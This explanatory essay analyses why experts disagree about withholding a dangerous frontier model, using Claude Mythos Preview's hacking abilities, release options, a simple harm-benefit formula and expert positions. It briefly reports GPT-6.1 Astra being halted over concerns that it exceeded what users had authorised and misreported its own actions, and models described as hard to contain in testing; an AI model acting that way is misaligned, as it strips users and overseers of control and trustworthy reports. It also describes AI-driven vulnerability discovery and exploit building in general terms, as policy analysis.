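# Why experts who agree that a frontier AI model is dangerous disagree about holding it back

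## Whether a danger is real and whether a model should be held back

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system at or near the most capable of its time. The company that trains one decides who may use it, and usually allows anyone with an account. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a finished model from the public on safety grounds, and security and AI researchers have argued about those decisions since. Much of the argument is between people who agree that the danger exists.

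The response to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows that experts can agree that a model is dangerous and still disagree about restricting it. Mythos finds security flaws in software and writes working attacks that exploit them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) judged the risks credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in security, wrote in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that it is by now uncontroversial that such models are powerful for attack as well as defence. But Saxe called a later ban on Mythos disastrous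 and wanted as many defenders as possible to have frontier models. Saxe accepts that locking models down may one day make sense, if the evidence supports it.

So Willison and Saxe could accept all the same test results and still disagree about release, which means the decision must also depend on something else.

### Hazard, risk and the degrees of release

A hazard is something a model can do, or tends to do, that could cause harm, whatever the likelihood. Risk is the likelihood and size of that harm, given who has access to the model and what protections exist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines risk similarly, as the probability and severity of harm to people, following an international product-safety standard.

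People easily confuse a hazard with a risk. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. That figure measures a hazard. The test systems had almost no defences, and in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the exercise to a striker scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told the magazine that every defender should take Mythos seriously, but that the expected harm was likely to be far below the worst case. These views are consistent because the first concerns the hazard and the second concerns the risk.

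"Release" also needs to be broken down, because a developer can hold a model back to different degrees. Holding back means deciding not to make a finished model generally available, either temporarily or permanently.

Under internal-only use, the model is available only to the developer's own staff and systems. This is the strictest form of holding a model back, but it still carries some risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know little about how companies decide to use them this way.

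A restricted release gives selected organisations access under agreed conditions. The standard example is Glasswing, which includes roughly 50 organisations according to Bruce Schneier and David Lie's essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026). A restricted release can be narrow or wide. Schneier and Lie accept that Anthropic was serious in holding Mythos back, but would also have given access to academic researchers and specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems.

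General release makes the model available to any customer, usually with safeguards against misuse, such as training, filters, monitoring and account checks. Willison quotes Anthropic's plan to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering any Mythos-class model at scale.

With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters. Anyone can then run or change the model, including by removing its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Many organisations already publish models this way, according to The Star's *Is Anthropic’s new AI really that scary?* (2026). Stanislav Fort, a security researcher quoted in the article, thinks that trying to contain the technology will therefore fail in the long run.

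*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes Axios reporting that, in November 2026, staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models altogether. Stopping training goes further than holding a model back, because there would be no finished model to withhold. Some of the people Axios spoke to described models that were hard to contain even in internal testing, which is a reason to doubt that restricting a model to internal use protects against every hazard.

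### Assessing a risk and managing it

In the 1970s, US public health regulators faced the difference between finding a danger and deciding what to do about it, as they fought long and bitter battles over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Congress asked for a study of how the agencies judged these risks. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment means using factual evidence to describe the harm that a hazard may do to people exposed to it. Risk management means weighing the possible responses and choosing one, based on the assessment as well as engineering, economic, social and political concerns.

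The committee divided assessment into four steps, and they carry over to AI models better than one might expect.

- **Hazard identification** asks whether a substance can cause the harm at all. A hacking test answers this sort of question about a model.
- **Dose-response assessment** asks how the harm grows with the dose. The rough counterpart for a model is how much more damage an attacker does with more, or freer, use of it.
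- **Exposure assessment** asks how many people meet the substance, and how much of it. For a model, this turns on who can log in and what the filters let through.
- **Risk characterisation** combines the other steps into an estimate of the harm, with its uncertainties.

Two experts who agree that a model is dangerous may agree only that it can cause harm, and not on how much harm to expect or what to do about it. In the committee's account of animal testing, laboratories gave one group of animals the highest dose they could tolerate, because a high dose gives the best chance of seeing whether a chemical causes cancer at all. People are exposed to far smaller doses, so scientists had to estimate the risk at those doses from the high-dose results, and they disagreed about how. Similarly, testing a model's hacking against undefended systems is a good way to find out whether it has the ability,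 but the results are poor evidence of how often a defended hospital will lose its records.

Choosing how to manage a risk "necessarily requires the use of value judgments", the National Research Council wrote, on matters such as how much risk is acceptable and whether the cost of control is reasonable. The committee saw that assessors also make policy choices whenever the data run out and they must pick one method of inference over another, so facts and values do not divide neatly between assessment and management. It advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation because the two activities need to inform each other. It also warned that even considerable improvements in assessment would not end the controversies, which suggests that another round of tests may not settle a dispute about releasing a model.

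The committee noted that an agency might also skip most of the steps and act right after hazard identification, for reasons of policy or law. Some AI developers have included the same shortcut in their safety frameworks, the published policies by which they test models and decide on release. Ziosi and colleagues describe companies that do not release a model if it crosses a capability threshold. Other companies require stronger protections at each successive threshold.

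OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra drew a tripwire argument. The concerns were about whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that OpenAI was right to withhold the model, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Recommending that a model be withheld without estimating its risk is coherent if a failed safety test is enough by itself, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the decision depends on how much harm a release would add.

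### A simple model of the decision

For people who do think that, a little arithmetic helps to find where they disagree. Take a hazard that works through misuse, such as hacking, and compare a general release with holding the model back:

**Added harm per month = A × m × s**

- **A** is the harm per month if attackers had free use of the model.
- **m** is the share of that harm they could not achieve with other tools. This is the marginal part, the part that the release adds.
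- **s** is the share of misuse that gets past the safeguards.

**D** is the benefit lost each month by holding back. It includes everything the model would have done for its users, and for a hacking model that includes the flaws that outside defenders would have found and fixed with it. Holding back is the better choice when A × m × s is larger than D.

In an invented example, two experts, Holt and Reed, have studied the same model. They agree that attackers with free use of it would do $400 million of harm a month, that half of all misuse would get past the safeguards (s = 0.5), and that keeping the model from the public would cost $60 million a month in lost benefits. They differ only about m, the share of the harm for which attackers would need this model. Holt thinks it is half (m = 0.5). Reed thinks it is a tenth (m = 0.1), because attackers could do the other 90 percent with tools they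 already have.

Holt and Reed agree on how dangerous the model is in the hands of attackers. By Holt's estimate, a general release adds 400 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $100 million of harm a month. That exceeds $60 million, so Holt would hold the model back. By Reed's estimate, it adds 400 × 0.1 × 0.5 = $20 million, so Reed would release it.

If a restricted release to selected organisations could deliver 60 percent of the benefit without any misuse, the benefit lost by not releasing the model fully would fall from $60 million to $24 million a month. Holt would restrict the model, because the $100 million a month in harm that Holt expects from a full release is well above $24 million. Reed would still release it fully, but only by a small margin, because Reed expects $20 million a month in harm.

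The table gives the monthly cost of each option in millions of dollars, counting harm added or benefit lost. For open weights, s = 1 because users can remove the safeguards. Internal-only use has the full $60 million loss and no misuse.

| Option | Holt (m = 0.5) | Reed (m = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-only use | 60 | 60 |
| Restricted release | 24 | 24 |
| General release with safeguards | 100 | 20 |
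| Open weights | 200 | 40 |

Reed, who favours release, prefers a restricted release to open weights. Both Reed and the expert who favours withholding the model prefer a restricted release to locking it away completely. They are close to a compromise when they have four options to consider, though they seemed opposed when the only choices were releasing the model or withholding it.

When general release is compared with internal-only use, the tipping point is m = 0.3, and the two experts' estimates are well to either side of it. When it is compared with a restricted release, the tipping point drops to m = 0.12, so a small rise in Reed's estimate, from 0.10 to 0.13, would lead Reed to agree with Holt. Holt would favour general release if the safeguards stopped more than 88 percent of misuse instead of half, because Holt's estimate of the added harm would then fall below $24 million.

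Experts can also disagree about the benefits of release. Suppose a third expert, Marsh, accepts all of Holt's estimates of harm but thinks the public would lose $120 million a month if the model were held back, twice Holt's figure. If the only choices are full release and no release, Marsh releases, because the $100 million harm is less than the $120 million loss. A restricted release that keeps 60 percent of the benefit would reduce the loss to $48 million, so Marsh would choose that instead. The restricted option changes the decision of Marsh, who chose release for its benefits, but not that of Reed, who chose it because the harm looked small.

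Real experts rarely state their numbers, but their arguments often show which letter they have in mind. Saxe holds that attackers already break into most networks when they choose to, so new flaws add little. That is a claim that m is low, while the hope that AI will finally give defenders the advantage is a claim that D is high. Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher quoted in The Star, was also talking about D when he said that hoarding such a tool fails to solve the real problem. Swire's doubts about the worst case concern the overall size of the harm. Pavel Gurvich, who runs the security company Tenzai, complained that sharing Mythos with so small a group does not help the field move forward, which amounts to disputing the 60 percent in the example.

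The formula is crude even for the attacks it covers, because it assumes the safeguards work equally well against all attackers. If they stop amateurs but miss professionals, and the professionals do most of the damage, the true figure will be worse than A × m × s. The formula also leaves out harm that involves no attacker, and GPT-6.1 Astra prompted concern about what a model might do in that case.

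### How long to hold back

Anthropic presented the restriction on Mythos partly as a way to give the software industry time to prepare. In the model, a temporary hold is no easier to justify than a permanent one. Holding back for T months averts harm of A × m × s × T and causes a loss of D × T, so T cancels when the two are compared. If holding back does more harm than good over one month, it does three times as much net harm over three.

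That changes if people use the time to repair flaws. By Reed's figures, a restricted release has a net cost of $4 million a month, or $12 million over a three-month hold. Suppose that during those months the selected organisations fix enough flaws to cut the added harm after release from $20 million a month to $15 million, and that this advantage lasts a year. This reduction must count only fixes beyond those defenders would have made with the model already public; otherwise the calculation overstates the benefit of the delay. The hold then saves $60 million at a cost of $12 million, so Reed should support it without changing any view about the danger.

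Willison's case depends on what the partners did with their time. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Scientific American reported that 99 percent of the flaws Mythos had found in major operating systems and browsers were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic backed Glasswing with $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In a later update, it said it would steadily shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patched software. That is the right direction, because the delay is useful only if patches reach users.

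Fixed costs are another reason T matters. A developer that restricts a model has to vet partners, write contracts and build a separate access system, and it pays for these once, however long the hold lasts. By Holt's figures, a restricted release saves $76 million a month. If setup cost $100 million, the hold would have to last about forty days to break even.

All of this assumes that the other numbers stay constant, but in this field they change. Lindner, a critic of the Mythos restriction quoted in Fortune (2026) a week after the announcement, predicted that China would have an equivalent model in five or six months whether or not Anthropic released Mythos. Once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, m falls towards zero, leaving no added harm to avert. If m falls in a straight line from Holt's 0.5 to zero over six months, Holt's case for a restricted release lasts about four and a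 half months. Lindner's forecast is therefore a good argument against an open-ended hold but a poor one against a short hold. It also makes repair in the early months more urgent.

### What the model leaves out

A is an average, so it does not distinguish steady losses from a small chance of catastrophe. A steady $400 million of harm a month and a 1 percent chance each month of a $40 billion disaster have the same A. Few governments would treat them alike, because a society that can absorb a stream of ordinary losses may not recover from a very large one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that single scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. They add that a frontier AI risk may involve several interacting scenarios rather than a single dominant one, and that there is little or no historical data for estimating rare and severe harms.

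Holt and Reed also seem too sure of their estimates. An expert who admitted more uncertainty might give even odds to m = 0.5 and m = 0.1. The expected harm from a general release would then be $60 million a month, the same as the benefit lost by keeping the model internal. With the two equal, the decision depends on a rule about which side has to prove its case, or a view about which mistake is easier to undo.

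The model also adds up dollars without accounting for who gains or loses them. The National Research Council traced part of the bitterness over chemicals to costs and benefits falling unequally on different groups, and the same is true here. Schneier on Security grants that it is sensible to let the biggest software vendors patch first. But the makers of hospital devices and regional banking software have to wait, and when something goes wrong there, the harm falls on "people who never had a say". The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that gated releases and export controls may also concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while doing little about the weaknesses that make attacks so damaging. Someone could put a price on that loss and include it in D, but in practice nobody does.

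Finally, someone has to estimate the harms and benefits of holding a model back. The developer knows most about the model, but it stands to lose revenue by withholding it and to gain publicity by announcing that it is too dangerous to sell. Security vendors and corporate security chiefs have, as Swire pointed out, a rational incentive to stress the worst that could happen. An expert can therefore agree with a decision and still object to how the company reached it. Fazl Barez, who leads the AI governance initiative at Oxford's Martin School, told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI's halt was great news, but that such choices should not rest solely on a company's voluntary process.

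## How experts divided over Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it set out its reasons and evidence mainly in three documents: a launch page for Project Glasswing, a technical post by its Frontier Red Team, and a system card. The Frontier Red Team probes the company's own models for dangerous abilities, and a system card is the long report on abilities and safety tests that developers issue with a new model. Few outsiders could try Mythos, so most of the experts who took a position that spring were reacting to what Anthropic had chosen to publish.

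### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks of testing, Mythos found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to the software's developers. It found some in every major operating system and web browser.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method for finding security flaws. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and had Mythos rank the files by how likely each was to contain an interesting bug. Then they had a separate copy of Mythos examine each file, starting with the highest ranked, with little instruction beyond finding a security flaw. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

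A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000. They turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that human reviewers had understandably missed. When another computer reported which stretch of data it had received, OpenBSD checked that the end of the stretch was plausible but never checked the start. If an attacker gave a start far enough away, the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD treated one number as both lower and higher than the data it was tracking. It then tried to write to an invalid address and crashed.

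Anthropic was also worried by Mythos's ability to build exploits, which are working means of using a vulnerability. Earlier models were bad at this. Given flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs a web page's code, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Across roughly a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6 reached the third of five grades of severity once, while Mythos took full control of ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos overnight for a way to run code on someone else's machine and had a complete exploit by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, later named this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited rollout.

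Glasswing began with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, for security work only. The restricted release was also a small commercial product, because once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6.

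### Anthropic's reasons, stated and otherwise

Anthropic expects models like Mythos to favour defenders in the end. Carlini and colleagues compare them to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard way of protecting open-source software. Anthropic worries about the period before defenders adapt, when attackers could gain more than defenders "if frontier labs aren’t careful about how they release these models". The company also expected similar abilities to spread before long, so it gave defenders the model first to help them prepare.

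People who favour general release could also cite the fuzzer comparison, because attackers could get fuzzers too and defenders still benefited more. To justify its restriction, Anthropic also has to argue that this transition will be faster and more disruptive than the last one. The best evidence for that is the jump in the ability to build exploits from one model to the next.

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted the public to have models of the same class eventually. That required safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to launch them first with an upcoming Opus model, where a faulty filter would do less damage, and to let security professionals apply for exemptions. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for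 a small set of companies.

No rule required Anthropic to restrict the model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is Anthropic's safety framework for the gravest harms, such as existential threats. Anthropic used it to assess the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even with a general release. The system card attributes the restriction largely to the risk of hacking.

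Those positions are consistent, since a wave of break-ins at hospitals and banks could do enormous damage without threatening civilisation. But they leave outsiders with no published threshold for checking the decision and no way to tell when the restriction should end. A month later, Logan Graham, who heads the Frontier Red Team, told The New York Times in an interview republished by The Star that "we truly do not have all the answers" and that Anthropic does not know the best way to roll out such models. The company therefore had no settled view for critics of the restriction to contradict.

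Anthropic may also have had other motives. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* points out that the company was short of computing capacity and that a leaked draft of the announcement reportedly described the model as very expensive to serve. A small release also makes it easier to set high prices and keeps most competitors from studying the model. But 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) argues that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by withholding it. These two arguments weaken each other, because a company cannot lose sales that it lacks the computers to serve. If capacity was as tight as Understanding AI suggests, Anthropic gave up less revenue than it seemed to, and withholding Mythos is weaker evidence of how dangerous it thought the model was.

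Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record in October by saying it had held Mythos back for four months.

### The value of a head start

Simon Willison backed the restriction because it gave trusted teams time to make repairs. Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who is now at the Foundation for American Innovation, admired the restriction and thought it lucky that a public-spirited company had developed such a model first. Ball's reason applies only to a developer one trusts, while Willison's would apply to any developer with a similar model and competent partners.

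Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, had used Mythos. He told The New York Times that it was significantly more powerful than existing systems in certain areas, including finding flaws that attackers can link together. Cisco was using that capability to decide which flaws to fix first. His account is better evidence about the hazard than anything an outsider could offer. It is less useful for judging who else should have had access, because Cisco was a launch partner and had the model before companies outside the programme.

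Katie Moussouris doubted that defenders could make many repairs during the head start. She helped create the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In Luta Security's *Vulnapalooza* (2026), she treated the surge of vulnerabilities as real but wrote that finding bugs "was never the hardest part". It takes longer to confirm each report, then write, test and install a fix. Organisations took a median of 38 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using. The average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack had fallen from 32 days in 2021 to 5 in 2023. In 2024 it fell below zero, meaning attackers typically got in before a patch was public.

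Moussouris therefore thought it lucky that Anthropic was limiting the flow of bug reports. She supported this part of the restriction because she thought maintainers would otherwise be overwhelmed. The concern was reasonable, since by late May they had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, according to Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026). Moussouris also had a commercial interest in raising it, because she runs Luta Security, which sells help with handling such reports.

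In June, when the US government put export controls on two later Anthropic models, Moussouris wrote that the controls harmed defence and did nothing to impede attackers. This is consistent with her position in April, because slowing down bug reports leaves defenders with the tool, whereas the export controls took it from them. But by then she had a tie to Anthropic, which had asked her to analyse the government's case, according to TechFinitive's *Don’t panic, says Katie Moussouris*.

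Stanislav Fort, a former Anthropic researcher, objected that the head start could not last with so many organisations building powerful systems. "Security by obscurity is one of the oldest bad ideas in the field," Fort told The New York Times. Anthropic also expects others to have the same abilities soon, but takes that as a reason for defenders to start now. Fort said wide sharing would become essential over time, which is compatible with holding the model back for a few months. Fort's company, Aisle, had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, according to Schneier on Security. As a security company, Aisle benefits if customers believe they can do without Mythos.

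A leak could also shorten the head start. Within about two weeks of the announcement, Anthropic was investigating a report that someone had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through a contractor's systems. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the security company Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that "it was bound to happen". Thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and each added organisation made a leak more likely. One intruder with access is a much smaller problem than a public launch, but the episode is evidence against assuming that a restricted release prevents all misuse.

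### Who was left out

Gary McGraw disagreed with the decision outright, telling The New York Times, "The technology is not too dangerous to release." McGraw argued that hoarding a tool does not solve the real problem, presumably insecure software.

That is true, but Anthropic had given the model to some 50 organisations so that they could fix software. McGraw's case for general release also requires that the defenders outside that group would together repair more with Mythos than attackers would break with it. That may well be right, but McGraw doesn't argue for it in these brief remarks.

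Pavel Gurvich of Tenzai, a security company without access to Mythos, made a narrower complaint. He said the announcement came with "very bold claims that we can’t assess", and that independent experts cannot learn how to defend against a model they cannot test. He took no position on whether Mythos was dangerous. Letting more researchers test the model would address his complaint without a general release, and would also benefit Tenzai.

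Others took Anthropic at its word. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reasoned that the company had shown many real bugs and won the cooperation of the biggest technology and security firms, and that a false claim would quickly backfire. This is a good reason to believe that Mythos can do impressive things, but a weaker one to believe that Anthropic's examples are typical.

Bruce Schneier and David Lie called Glasswing the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers have long urged, but complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". They wanted to know how often Mythos reports flaws that don't exist. This affects how dangerous the model is, because an attacker who has to sort through thousands of false alarms still needs skilled staff.

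Anthropic reported that human reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. But Anthropic had sorted those reports before the reviewers saw them, so the figure is weak evidence about the model's raw output. Carlini and colleagues partly answer Schneier and Lie's question for errors in how programs handle memory, where an automatic tool can confirm whether a bug is real. They had found no false alarms when using the tool on the video software FFmpeg. The question remained open for the many security flaws of other kinds.

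Carlini and colleagues conceded that outsiders would find some of their claims hard to verify, because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. They instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents they were keeping secret. Once developers fix a flaw, Anthropic can release the document describing it, and anyone can confirm that it matches the code. A match would prove that Anthropic had that finding in April, but not how many mistaken findings came with it.

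Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. They did not ask for Mythos to be made widely available, but they thought the decision should not be left to one company.

They wanted specialists involved because Mythos probably works best on the sort of software most common in its training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and worst on industrial control systems or medical devices. An attacker who knows those systems well could make up for the model's weakness, but defenders with the same knowledge had no access to Mythos.

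More testers would mean more chances of a leak, so the remedy Gurvich, Schneier and Lie favour would worsen the problem Lindner describes. Anthropic accepted some of that risk in June, when it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.

### A serious advance and an overstated alarm

Ciaran Martin called Mythos "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. Peter Swire told Scientific American that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors considered it "pretty much what was expected". Both are academics who used to work in or advise government. In the article, neither gave an opinion on the restriction.

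Swire recognised the risk in the ability that worried Anthropic most, saying that after Mythos it will be easier to turn a known flaw into something an attacker can use. The disagreement is over how much harm will follow. Swire and Martin suspected that incentives were inflating the estimates, and Martin observed that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". Martin's observation applies to Anthropic, to the security companies on both sides of the argument and, to a degree, to the coverage. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* opens with a disclosure that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic.

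An incentive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but the claim may still be true. A lower estimate of harm is also compatible with a short hold, as Reed's example showed.

### Doubting the danger itself

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, made a different argument in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He wrote that the test had been much easier than real life because sandboxing, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer, was off. He added that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

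The objection about sandboxing is fair for the Firefox results. As Understanding AI explains, that test covered one layer of the browser's defences, so the attacks would not have taken over a real user's machine. Most of the successes also relied on two bugs that Mozilla had since patched. However, Carlini and colleagues also describe a browser exploit in which Mythos combined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence on whether Mythos was merely incremental and found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws. The comparison with open-weight models concerns what a release would add, and even people who fully accept the hazard make that comparison.

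Marcus returned to the subject in June, after Anthropic had released a model of the same class with safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus noted that the world had not ended, that Anthropic's valuation had leapt after the original warning, and that the model was suddenly no longer too dangerous to release. The valuation is a fair point about motive. The other two points prove little, because attackers did not have general access during those two months and Anthropic had said in April that it would add safeguards before a wider release.

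If Marcus is right, there was never much to hold back, and arguments about head starts and trusted partners hardly matter. Better tests of the model could show whether he is right, but they would not settle the disagreements among the people in the table below, so the table omits him.

| Person | View of the hazard | View of the restriction | Premise that carries the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
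| Simon Willison | Credible | A reasonable trade-off | Trusted teams will use the extra time to fix software |
| Dean Ball | Serious | Admired it | Anthropic is a responsible company to hold such a model |
| Katie Moussouris (Luta Security) | Real | Welcomed the slow flow of bug reports; opposed later government limits | Repairing flaws is harder than finding them |
| Bruce Schneier and David Lie | Serious, but of unproven size | Responsible, but too narrow and too secretive | Outsiders need data to judge the decision, and specialists can find what vendors miss |
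| Pavel Gurvich (Tenzai) | Undecided | Too few testers | Experts cannot assess or prepare for a model they cannot test |
| Gary McGraw | Not great enough to prevent release | Opposed it | Withholding a tool leaves insecure software as it was |
| Stanislav Fort (Aisle) | Real, and spreading to other developers | Cannot work for long | Too many organisations are building similar systems |
| Ciaran Martin | A big deal, but not apocalyptic | Took no side | Success against weak defences overstates the harm to well-defended systems |
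| Peter Swire | A significant advance, with expected harm far below the worst case | Took no side | Those who raise the alarm have reasons to stress the worst case |

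## How much danger a release adds to what already exists

Gary Marcus and Stanislav Fort both argued in April 2026 that smaller public models could already do some of what Mythos did. If so, Mythos's marginal risk, which is m in the formula A × m × s, was lower than it seemed. Estimates of m often differ because experts compare the model with different things.

### How to measure marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a procedure for measuring marginal risk. They designed it for open-weight models, but the steps work for any release:

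1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without the model.
3. Count the existing defences, such as spam filters, security patches and laws.
4. Look for evidence of what the model adds, given the answers so far.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with the help of the same model.
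6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

For the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues allow an analyst to compare a release with the world as it stands or with a more restricted release of the same model. The second comparison requires checking how well the restricted version's safeguards work, since they may also fail.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses whether seven published studies of misuse show how much risk open models add, and finds six of them incomplete. One study, for example, showed that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it can't show that releasing the model makes things worse.

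Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the automated search for software flaws, the example closest to Mythos. Attackers had used fuzzers and free break-in kits for years. Defenders had the same tools, paid outsiders to report bugs, and layered their protections so that one flaw would not expose everything. The team knew of no case of attackers using an open model to automate the search, and judged the marginal risk low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier to produce and the defences were poor.

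The low rating for software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and using them, and on improving models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions were reasonable in February 2024. By 2026, Mythos had put the second in doubt, and Project Glasswing was in effect an attempt to keep the first true. The 2024 rating is therefore poor evidence about Mythos, though the method still applies.

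Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their procedure is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of releasing it and the downsides of withholding it.

### What Mythos added in government tests

Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often lump different hacking threats together. With Mythos, it helps to separate three abilities: finding unknown flaws, turning a flaw into a working exploit, and taking over a whole network after getting in. The added danger also depends on the attacker. A state intelligence agency already employs people who can do all three, so a model mostly saves it time, while an amateur could gain abilities that would otherwise take years to learn.

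Attackers had capable models before Mythos. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, models showed sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was notably better. Anyone could buy access to Opus 4.6, so it is a fair baseline for measuring what Mythos added.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both. Mythos's 73 percent success rate on expert-level tasks comes from AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. These exercises test one skill at a time. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos finished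 the test in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

An average gain of six steps can understate what a better model adds, because an attacker who wants to control the network must complete all 32. Small improvements in reliability matter more in a long attack. If a model succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time and one failure ends the attempt, it will complete all 32 steps about 19 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it will complete them about 52 percent of the time.

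The main weakness of this evidence, which Ciaran Martin illustrated with his goalkeeper comparison, is that there were almost no defences to count at the third step of the procedure. The model also started with access to the network and was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. These results are a reason to expect substantial marginal risk for a small clinic with out-of-date software, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk to a large bank.

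### What smaller models could already do

Fort's company, Aisle, tested how much of Anthropic's showcase other models could reproduce. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight small or cheap models the piece of code containing a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder to find. One open-weight model worked out the full chain of errors, another worked out part of it, and a third labeled the code robust.

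Models can find a vulnerability much more easily when they are shown the relevant code than when they have to search for it. A reader in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* called this the difference between finding a needle in a haystack and telling a needle from a single straw. Fort accepted the limitation and, because the models often had hints as well as the right code, described their performance as an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

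A second problem emerged after publication, when a critic gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A model that called all code vulnerable would have done just as well on the vulnerable version. Only one of the six models was right in all its runs on both versions.

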